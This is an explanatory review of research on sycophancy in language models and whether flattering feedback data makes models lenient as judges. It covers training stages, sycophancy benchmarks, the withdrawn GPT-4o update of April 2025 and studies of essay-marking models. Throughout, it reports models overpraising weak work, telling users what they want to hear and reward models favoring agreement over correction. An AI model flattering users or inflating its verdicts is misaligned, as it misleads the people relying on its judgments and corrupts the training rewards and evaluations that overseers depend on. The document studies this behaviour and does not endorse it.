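# Flattery in feedback training data and lenient language-model judges

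## How one model comes to be both assistant and judge

Language models are programs that produce text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained to respond to people's requests. Users often ask for comments on something they have made, such as an essay, a piece of code or a business plan. Schools, companies and AI developers also use the same models to score a piece of work, choose the better of two pieces, or decide whether a piece passes. A model doing this is a *judge*, whoever wrote the work. Some of the comments that assistants train on are more favorable than the work deserves, and this leniency may carry over when they act as judges.

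Suppose a tenth-grade student writes a weak essay on driverless cars that makes one claim, repeats it in three paragraphs and offers no evidence. The student asks a chatbot for comments, and it replies that the essay is thoughtful and well organised before suggesting smoother transitions. A week later, the school uses the same model to grade the whole class's essays with a marking scheme from 1 to 6. The model gives this essay a 4, though a careful teacher would give it a 2. If the essay had instead come from another model during training, the 4 could be the training signal that makes that model more likely to write similar essays.

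The student is invented, but both parts of the story are common. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) followed a course in which 81% of students used ChatGPT for feedback on their essays. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading systems, including the April 2026 versions of Claude and ChatGPT, on more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The systems matched the human examiners' grade band between 35% and 65% of the time, and they routinely overvalued the essays that examiners had ranked lowest. The same systems also wrote feedback for the students.

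*Flattery* here means praising a person's work more than its quality warrants. *Leniency* is a judge's tendency to rate work above its true quality, or to pass work that should fail. The question is whether training a model on flattering feedback raises the scores it gives as a judge.

### The training stages

Most language-model judges are trained assistants that have been instructed to grade, so the effects of their assistant training persist when they do. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, describe a sequence of steps that most developers now follow, with variations.

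Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any style, but it does not reliably follow instructions. The training text includes book reviews, teachers' comments and forum arguments, so a base model can probably produce both praise and criticism before anyone trains it as an assistant.

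*Supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, comes next. The developer collects prompts with example replies and adjusts the model to make those replies more probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Some examples are *feedback data*, in which an assistant comments on work a user has submitted. If such an example pairs a weak essay with warm praise, training on it makes the model more likely to praise weak essays warmly.

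*Preference training* uses comparisons between replies. A rater reads two replies to the same prompt and marks one as better. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give the preferred reply in each pair a higher score, and adjusts the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the pairs. Either method can teach the assistant to flatter if raters tend to pick the kinder of two comments, even if nobody writes a flattering example.

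*Reinforcement learning* is the general method behind the reward-model version. The assistant writes replies, something rates them, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating can come from a reward model, a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, users' thumbs-up clicks, or a judge. Developers combine these sources, and the combination affects how the model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that included, among other changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more *sycophantic* (inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear), and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI attributed this to the combined changes weakening the main reward signal, which had until then limited sycophancy.

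Flattery may come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies as well as from preference training and rewards. Yang and colleagues tested three openly documented model families at each stage of training, on three sycophancy benchmarks. After SFT, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The models are small, and none of the benchmarks has a model comment on a submitted piece of work, so the result is only indirect evidence about flattery. It is still a good reason to count example replies as part of "training on flattering feedback", along with preferences and rewards.

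### How a judge is prompted

Before 2023, a developer comparing two chatbots could pay people to judge their answers, which was slow and expensive, or measure how many words each answer shared with a reference answer, which works badly for open-ended questions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied using GPT-4, then among the strongest models, as the judge instead, an approach they called "LLM-as-a-judge". GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Others were trying the same thing, but the practice became standard after this paper.

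That 80% covers judgments about which of two answers is better. It doesn't measure whether a judge's marks are too high, because a judge that overrated every answer by the same amount would still pick the same winners.

Turning an assistant into a judge takes nothing more than a prompt. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the work, C is the context around it, ⊕ stands for joining the two, P is the model's probability function over possible texts, and E is the verdict. The context holds the instructions and the marking scheme. It may also hold an *attribution*, a statement of whose work it is. The friendly comment that the student received came out of the same P, with a different C. So the whole question could be put as one about how far a habit that training instilled under one kind of context shows up under another.

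In *pointwise* judging the model scores one piece of work alone. A short prompt of this kind might be:

> Here is a marking scheme and an essay by a tenth-grade student. Decide how well the essay meets the scheme. Give your reasons in two sentences, then a whole number from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest).
>
> Marking scheme: {scheme}
>
> Essay: {essay}

In *pairwise* judging it chooses the better of two:

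> Here are two essays on the same question. Which one argues its case better? Answer "first", "second" or "tie".
>
> Question: {question}
>
> First essay: {essay 1}
>
> Second essay: {essay 2}

Scoring a hundred essays pointwise takes a hundred prompts, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. But pointwise scores can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Leniency would appear as such a shift, with scores rising overall, and pairwise comparisons can hide it. A judge can also be asked a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this program do what the specification requires?", in which case a lenient judge passes faulty work.

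### Three judging roles, and AI feedback

A *grader* marks other people's work for a third party. In the school's use of the model, for example, the verdict goes into a table of marks and the student is not part of the conversation. A *reviewer* assesses work for the person who made it, as when an author asks whether a manuscript is ready to send out. This is almost the same as the assistant's ordinary job of commenting on users' work, so a lenient review may just be flattery expressed as a score. A *critic* assesses the model's own output, usually to improve it. There may be no human author in the exchange, so politeness is not an obvious explanation if a critic is too generous.

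Reviewing work for its author resembles the feedback data more closely than grading work with no author present. A flattering assistant would be expected to give high marks as a reviewer. If it also gave high marks as a grader, that would be stronger evidence that flattery had carried over into judging, provided the marks had no other cause.

*AI feedback* means using a model's verdicts as the reward in training, in place of human ratings or alongside them. The verdict may be a preference between two replies or a weighted sum of scores on rubric items, as described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) places AI feedback in a line of methods that leads to "self-rewarding" schemes, in which a model generates its own training rewards. *AudioRSI* (2026), a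 recent example from audio reasoning, uses the same set of weights as assistant, critic and source of reward. A copy of the model compares the model's own attempts at a problem in pairs, and training adds each attempt's average result against the others to its reward for a correct final answer.

### Correlation and transfer

Finding that a model is both flattering and lenient shows a correlation between the two traits, but not that training on flattering feedback made it lenient. That effect would be *transfer*, a change in how a model judges that comes from training it on a different task, in this case giving feedback.

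Transfer has a simple definition in terms of scores. Let A be a model whose feedback data were accurate, and let F be a copy whose training differed only in that the comments were flattering. Both score the same n pieces of work, w₁ to wₙ. Then

transfer = (1/n) Σ [F(wᵢ) − A(wᵢ)]

The formula doesn't include the work's true quality, so transfer and leniency can differ. Suppose the driverless-car essay deserves a 2, and F gives it a 4 while A gives it a 3. F is lenient by two points, but only one of them is transfer, because A was already lenient by one point without any flattering data. If A instead gives the same essay a 1 and F gives it a 2, there is a full point of transfer but no leniency, because the flattering data happened to cancel out A's harshness.

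Most of what is known about models as markers concerns the correlation between praise and marks. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had several GPT and Llama models score more than 5,000 essays and write feedback on them. The models scored short or underdeveloped essays higher than human raters did, and essays that received more praise tended to receive higher scores. Although these results closely resemble the student's case, the prompt asked for feedback that explained the score, so the two would be expected to match. An accurate marker would also produce this correlation across essays, since good essays deserve more praise and higher marks.

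A high mark for a weak essay does not have to come from flattery. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave 1,000 school essays to 18 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). On average, essays that human raters had scored 1 out of 6 received 2.15, and essays they had scored 6 received 4.00. The models were giving marks closer to the middle of the scale, and 12 of the 18 were harsher than the human raters overall. The higher marks for the weakest essays are also partly due to the limits of the scale, because an essay that deserves the lowest mark can only be mismarked upwards. Other models do tend to be generous. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) reports a study in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays under several prompts. Their average marks were higher than the human ones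 in all but one case, though they too raised weak essays and lowered strong ones.

Even if a model really is both flattering and lenient, it might have acquired the two traits separately or from a common source, such as inattention to flaws. A model that fails to detect missing evidence in an essay will praise the essay in conversation and mark it too high under a marking scheme, even if it was never trained on flattering feedback.

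Habits that look alike can also have different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 checkpoints (saved copies of a model from successive stages of training) from five model lineages. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt. The base models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every later checkpoint did. Researchers call both habits sycophancy. If these habits can arise at different stages of training, flattery and leniency can too.

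The nearest thing to a direct test of whether a model's writing habits carry over to its judging looked at predictability, not flattery. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models from base model through SFT and DPO, and used every stage both to write short stories and to judge pairs of them. Training made the stories more predictable. Measured by a model from the other family, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and about 24% to 25% less in the other. Training barely changed the models' preference for predictable stories when they judged which story was better, though it should have increased that preference if their judging followed their writing. The estimated shift was under one percentage point in every case, but the data don't rule out a shift of about five points on the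 pairs that differed most.

So changing what a model writes may not change how it judges, even though it uses the same weights for both. It is unclear how far this applies to flattery, because a flattering comment assesses someone's work and is therefore much closer to judging than predictable prose, which is a matter of style. The judge also only compared stories in pairs, so the test could not have detected whether it had become equally more generous to every story.

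## Unearned praise and how it enters training data

Praise is flattery when it makes the work sound better than it is, so even enthusiastic praise isn't flattery if the work has earned it. The wording alone can't settle the question, because "a well-argued essay" can be an accurate description of one essay and flattery of another. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define praise as a positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performance or products. This definition excludes warmth, which is a matter of tone. "I understand why you feel that way" is kind but evaluates nothing, though experiments have found that training a model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic. The definition also excludes agreement. A model can agree with an essay's conclusion without evaluating the essay, or reject the conclusion and still call the writing superb, and there is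 some evidence that models represent excessive praise and excessive agreement separately.

Most research on sycophancy has measured agreement, so several of the studies below bear on flattery only by analogy.

### Hard cases

A comment can flatter even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a chatbot might correctly say that the driverless-car essay, which deserves a 2 out of 6, has a clear opening sentence and faultless spelling, and say nothing else. Someone who asks for comments expects to hear about the main problems, so the student will reasonably conclude that the essay is decent. It therefore makes sense to assess the comment as a whole. One way is to show teachers the comment without the essay and ask them what mark the essay probably got. If they guess 4, the comment flatters by two points.

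Kind wording around an accurate verdict passes the same test. For example, nobody would guess a 4 after reading this feedback: "You've picked a good topic and you obviously care about it. At the moment the essay repeats one claim without evidence, so it would get a 2."

Encouragement for a beginner is harder to classify. Vennemeyer and colleagues count "Great job" from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as warranted when a five-year-old solves a simple arithmetic problem, but they count "Great work!" as excessive when an engineer does similar arithmetic. People constantly adjust praise in this way, and it misleads nobody as long as the standard is clear, as in "good for a first attempt". Training data often leaves the standard out. A model might then be trained on weak work paired with strong praise, with nothing to show that the work was judged by a beginner's standard. Sincere encouragement could conceivably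 teach leniency too, because a grader has to hold everyone to one marking scheme.

### The 2023 test of biased feedback

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) devised the test of feedback that later work has mostly reused. They asked five assistants (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) to comment on solutions to mathematics problems, poems by various models, and short arguments that GPT-3.5 had been told to write with a logical error. They made each request in neutral form as a baseline, then repeated it with an added sentence such as "I really like the argument", "I wrote the argument", "I really dislike the argument" or "I did not write the argument". GPT-4 then picked the more positive of the baseline comment and the new one.

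For each domain d, let L(d) be the share of texts on which the comment became more positive than the baseline when the user implied a liking for the text, and D(d) the same share when the user implied a dislike. Then

feedback sycophancy = average over d of [L(d) − D(d)]

All the assistants adjusted their comments to the user's apparent preference. In one example, the text correctly argued that the sun looks white from space because sunlight mixes all the visible colors. Claude 2 called the argument strong and its key premise accurate when the user liked it, but called the same premise flawed when the user disliked it.

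*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) gives figures for another model, Starling-LM. Its comments on poems were more positive than the baseline 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comment was more positive and could not call a tie, so if the user's opinion had no effect, the score would have been about 50%. Dislike therefore moved Starling-LM's comments more than liking did, possibly because its baseline comments had little room to get warmer.

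The metric's main weakness as a measure of flattery is that it compares a model's comments with one another and never with the quality of the work. A model that called every poem a masterpiece, whatever the user felt about it, would score close to zero.

Researchers still use the test. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, asked for an explicit rating from 1 to 5 and measured how much the rating of the same text changed depending on whether the user liked it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports feedback positivity for Llama 3.1 8B, where lower is better. Prompting the model not to be sycophantic cut its average from 49.4 to as low as 25.3. The paper's own method, which prunes parts of the network, left the average at 49.9.

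### Measuring praise against what is warranted

Vennemeyer and colleagues built a measure that does take the quality of the work into account. A language model goes through a reply sentence by sentence and marks any praise as directed at the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It also rates the intensity of each instance from 0 to 1. Adding up the intensities for one target gives the observed praise, P. The warranted praise, W, is

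W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

where V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the quality expected of that user, both from 0 to 1. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so warranted praise levels off at α however well the user does. The excess is P − W, or zero if W is larger. A weighted sum of the excesses for person, process and outcome gives the final score.

Suppose a child and an engineer each solve a problem perfectly (V = 1) and each receive praise totaling 1.5. The child's E is 0.2 and the engineer's is 0.95. With invented parameters α = 2, β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 4, the child's warranted praise is 1.92, so there is no excess. The engineer's is 1.10, so the excess is 0.40.

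The formula handles two of the hard cases poorly. It has no term for criticism, so a blunt and accurate verdict doesn't offset the kind sentences around it. It can also miss selective praise, because leaving out an essay's main fault doesn't increase P.

To fit the parameters, two researchers labelled 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as containing excessive praise or not. The score reached an AUROC of 0.919 on replies held back from the fitting. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen excessive reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Asking GPT-5.4 directly to judge the replies gave an AUROC of only 0.700, which suggests that a developer can't simply ask a strong model to filter flattery out of a dataset. Two schoolteachers who had only the definition of praise also labelled replies. They agreed with each other moderately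 well, and the score reached an AUROC of 0.843 against their labels.

A simpler version of the measure, using only observed praise, scored 0.851 against the researchers' labels. Adding the quality of the contribution raised the score only to 0.863, and most of the remaining gain came from adding the user's expected ability. So the labels reflect whether praise suited the person at least as much as whether it suited the work, although the work is what matters for judging.

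By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies contained excessive praise, as did 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 29.0% of Qwen3 30B's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude's was 0.3% for chemistry problems and 41.9% for moral reasoning. GPT-5.4's rate for moral reasoning was 53.9% and DeepSeek's was 67.7%. Claude's rate for moral reasoning was lower, at 29.6%, according to the human labels, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Still, flattery seems to be rare where an answer is plainly right or wrong and common where quality is a matter of judgment, as it is with most essays and business plans.

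Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised the rate of excessive praise in all four models. In Qwen3, it rose from 20.4% to 37.7%. Most of the excess was praise of outcomes, and the models were especially prone to call ordinary contributions insightful or nuanced, much as a lenient reviewer does.

Praise also followed merit only weakly. The researchers sorted GPT-5.4's replies into ten groups by how much praise the situation warranted. Average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while the praise GPT-5.4 gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The model overpraised poor contributions and underpraised excellent ones, much as the essay markers in Rangel and Davalos's study pulled their marks towards the middle of the scale. However, the contributions were short answers and statements, not full essays or programs.

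### How flattery gets into the data

People usually suspect that unearned praise enters training data through human raters. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic had used in training, and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features. These included truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views, but not praise for the user's work. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the rater had chosen. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also favored truthful replies.

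A reward model trained on such choices can pick up the same tendency. Claude 2's reward model, which Sharma and colleagues call a preference model, scored a persuasive reply endorsing a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a stress test, because the researchers had selected the sycophantic replies for persuasiveness from thousands of attempts. Feedback sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but it was already present at the start. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* found only a marginal difference on 100 poems between OpenChat-3.5 and Starling-LM, which was trained from it with reinforcement learning. The effect of reinforcement learning evidently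 depends on the reward model.

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and these may favor flattery more than human raters do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote replies to 100 opinionated questions to make them more sycophantic, with phrases such as "your insightful question". People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. Giving models written principles doesn't reliably prevent this. Gaebler and colleagues had three models rank replies according to Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, and fitted a reward to each model's rankings. The reward fitted to Gemma 3's rankings still favored sycophancy, while Qwen3's was close to neutral and GPT-OSS's penalized it.

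Users supply another signal when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots giving advice were 49% more likely than humans to affirm the user's existing view, and people liked the responses. A student told that their essay is thoughtful is probably more likely to click thumbs-up than one told that it deserves a 2.

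The last route is the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning, some of which existing models write. If an earlier model overpraised weak essays, its comments can become the next model's examples of ideal answers. The new model can then learn to flatter even if no rater in its own training preferred flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update shows thumbs-up feedback leading to flattery in a widely used product. The programmer Simon Willison cited a Reddit post as a favorite example. A user had asked GPT-4o about a business selling literal "shit on a stick". The model called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and, according to the post's title, recommended putting $30,000 into it.

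OpenAI had tested each change in the update separately, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial. The combined model then did well on the company's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. The company completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap until it could restore the previous version.

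User approval was both a reward in training and the main argument for releasing the model. If people give a thumbs-up to replies that flatter them, a trial that counts thumbs-ups will make a flattering model look like an improvement.

This well-known case is limited evidence about causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results for a version of the update with only the thumbs-up reward removed.

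### The dispute over preference training

For several years the common explanation of sycophancy was that people prefer agreeable replies and preference training teaches models to supply them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-model version of preference training.) In an idealized form, this training multiplies the probability of each reply y by e^(βr(y)), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For any behavior g that a reply may show,

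change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where Z is the rescaling factor and the covariance is over the original model's replies. Put simply, a behavior becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the replies that the reward favors. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its replies, and that endorsing earns a reward of 1 and correcting earns 0. With β = 1, training raises the rate to about 54%. If the model never endorsed the belief to begin with, there would be nothing to amplify.

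Weak training pushes a model towards agreement when agreeing replies get a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in reward to how raters choose between one agreeing and one correcting reply. It depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins, not on how often raters lean towards agreement. For example, if raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons and 5% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative, and the reward will favor correction.

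They tested this on factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Sampling more replies and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

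The covariance formula applies to any behavior, including flattery, but the researchers did not measure whether reward models score unearned praise above accurate criticism. They conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. Feedback on the rater's own essay would be an extreme case, because the rater has a stake in the verdict.

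Two later studies question how much preference data explains flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices, using a language model to rate how far each reply validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects choices from five countries.

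Validation was often deserved where the gap was large. For sound claims about the user's own actions and work, the category closest to feedback, the gaps were 15.1, 11.5 and 3.1 points. One exception was that Chatbot Arena voters favored the more validating reply by 23.4 points even when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid.

This contradicts Sharma and colleagues less than it first appears to. Both teams studied HH-RLHF and found a modest preference for agreement. The newer study also found that much of the agreement was justified. But a model trained on those choices may still learn that agreement is rewarded in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, and Shapira and colleagues argue that even a small gap in reward can grow under training. The audit did not include training a model on the three datasets.

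Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the verdicts of an AI judge. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, and wrote one rubric emphasizing each value and another suppressing it. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the suppressing rubrics. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 percentage points; its emphasizing rubric rewarded replies that "validate" users' views. For values chosen at random, the emphasizing rubric sometimes led to more inappropriate agreement than the suppressing one and sometimes to less.

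The other study is Yang and colleagues' comparison of training stages. Even in the four cases where preference training raised sycophancy, it did so by only 4.2 points on average. The benchmark nearest to flattery measures social sycophancy, which includes validating users' feelings and accepting their framing of a problem. The scores on it were as follows:

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
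|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

They also found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. Supervised fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly, on average, as preference examples, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples. In all three model families, the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly were all supervised fine-tuning datasets. But the replies that raters preferred activated it more than the ones they rejected, so the preference data also leaned towards sycophancy.

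A habit that appears at one stage of training may have come from somewhere else. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples, and that those models had themselves been through preference training. The older models could have picked up the habit from human preferences and passed it on through their replies. The researchers can't trace this because the older models' training recipes are not public.

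## What makes a judge lenient

A judge's leniency can be expressed as the average gap between the marks it gives and the marks the work deserves. For n pieces of work, let tᵢ be the mark that piece i deserves and sᵢ the mark that the judge gives it. Then

leniency = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)

and a negative value means that the judge is harsh. Nobody knows exactly what mark an essay deserves, so researchers usually put human marks in the place of t. Most of the results below therefore show leniency relative to people, who make mistakes too.

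*Discrimination* is a judge's ability to rate better work above worse work, however high or low its marks are overall. One simple measure is the share of pairs that the judge ranks correctly.

### Generous marks in the right order

Suppose five essays deserve marks from 1 to 5 on the six-point scale, and a 3 is enough to pass. Three imaginary judges mark them:

| Deserved mark | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
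|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| **Average (deserved: 3)** | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10, with 3 ties |

Judge A marks every essay exactly one point too high, so its ranking is perfect and subtracting 1 would correct its marks. Judge B's average mark is right, but it ranks the essays worse than chance. Judge C gives marks that are too close to the middle, as the models in Rangel and Davalos's study did. It is lenient on the two weakest essays and harsh on the two strongest, and these errors cancel out in the average.

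All three judges pass one of the two essays that should fail, so each has a *false acceptance rate* (the share of faulty work that a judge passes) of 50%. Only Judge A, however, is lenient on average.

Researchers in educational measurement have long separated a marker's severity from the quality of the work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one of their methods, many-facet Rasch measurement, to people and language models rating summaries. If y is the rating that rater r gives summary i on one aspect of quality, d, then

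log [P(y = c + 1) / P(y = c)] = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c

Here θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on that aspect, and τ is how hard it is to get from rating c to the next one up. A lenient rater has a low ρ. Lowering ρ by 1 multiplies the odds of the higher of two neighboring ratings by e, or about 2.7, for every summary. Estimating θ and ρ together helps avoid mistaking a generous rater for one who happened to get good work. But the formula uses the same severity for a rater whatever the quality of the work, so it would not detect the problem with Judge C.

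### Saying "correct" when in doubt

A simpler model is enough for yes-or-no verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had eleven language models mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, using a list of reference answers. Human markers almost always agreed with one another, so there was little doubt about the right verdict.

Their model of a judge has two parameters. The judge gives the right verdict with probability Pc. Otherwise, it marks the answer "correct" with probability P+, regardless of whether the answer is right.

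A wrong answer gets through only if the judge fails to assess it properly, which has probability 1 − Pc, and then says "correct" anyway. So

false acceptance rate = (1 − Pc) × P+

A right answer gets through if the judge assesses it properly, or if it doesn't and says "correct" anyway:

true acceptance rate = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+

Pc is the second rate minus the first, so it measures how well the judge discriminates. P+ describes the direction of the judge's bias when it can't discriminate.

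Thakur and colleagues estimated Pc = 0.70 and P+ = 0.87 for Mistral-7B, which gives a false acceptance rate of 0.30 × 0.87, or 26%, and a true acceptance rate of 96%. For JudgeLM-7B they estimated 0.68 and 0.19, which gives a false acceptance rate of 6% and a true acceptance rate of 74%. The two judges are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but Mistral-7B accepts four times as many wrong answers, and JudgeLM-7B rejects a quarter of the right ones. Both are small, old models, included here only to illustrate the method.

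The JudgeLM-7B figures are also doubtful. If a share s of the answers is right, the judge's pass rate differs from s by (1 − Pc)(P+ − s), so a judge inflates the average only if P+ is larger than s. People passed about 70% of the answers. Using that as s, and a P+ of 0.19, JudgeLM-7B should have passed about 54%, but its scores in the same paper average about 75%. The formula fits Mistral-7B better, though still roughly, with a predicted pass rate of 75% and an actual rate of 80%.

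One reason to distrust the model is that it assumes the kind of mistake doesn't matter. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of incomplete answers. A judge like this will look strict or lenient depending on whether the answers it grades are plainly wrong or partly right.

In the trivia test, Mistral-7B also behaved like Judge A. Its scores were about 10 points above the human ones, while GPT-4 Turbo's were about a point below, yet both ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

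### Biases that can pass for leniency

A judge can also give a high mark because a piece is long, because it comes first, or because the judge wrote it. These biases raise some marks relative to others, whereas general leniency raises them all. The two are easy to confuse when a test is small or lopsided.

Zheng and colleagues found that language-model judges tended to favor longer answers, but the essay-marking models that Rangel and Davalos tested erred the other way. Human marks rose steeply with essay length, and the models' marks rose much less. The median model overmarked the shortest fifth of the essays by 0.52 points and undermarked the longest fifth by 0.78, so it would seem generous to someone who tested it only on short essays.

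Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) measured several of these effects together in *Agents-as-Peers*. Twelve models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. In the main condition, the answers came in random order without the models' names, and the models gave 55,440 scores to answers other than their own. When the order was fixed, the model whose answers always came first scored 0.39 points higher. Position may not explain the whole increase, because each model kept the same position throughout.

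Most of the models also scored their own answers higher than the other models did. This gap may reflect self-preference, but general leniency can also produce it. If a model gives every answer a 9, including its own, and the other models give its answers an 8, the gap is one point even though the model hasn't favored itself.

In the study, models that their peers scored higher tended to give lower scores themselves (r = −0.685). Margalit and colleagues caution that twelve models are too few to show that stronger models are inherently harsher judges. Part of the correlation comes from the design, because no model scores its own answers. The best model therefore judges slightly worse work than the others do, and a harsh judge lowers every model's score except its own. If quality and generosity were unrelated and varied equally, these two effects alone would give a correlation of about −0.18,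 which leaves most of the observed correlation unexplained.

### Student essays

Recent models often mark essays more harshly than people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven gave lower marks on average than the human correctors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points lower, and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points higher. On 1,400 English-language school essays, all eleven models tested were harsher than two trained raters, by 12% to 31% of the scale on average. The two raters differed from each other by about 1%.

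On the Brazilian essays, all twelve models' marks correlated about equally well with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56). A school that chose its judge by correlation would not learn that two of the models differed by 219 points.

Newer versions were sometimes harsher and sometimes more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Rewording the English marking scheme in the prompt changed the models' severity ranking considerably, though rewording the Portuguese one changed it little.

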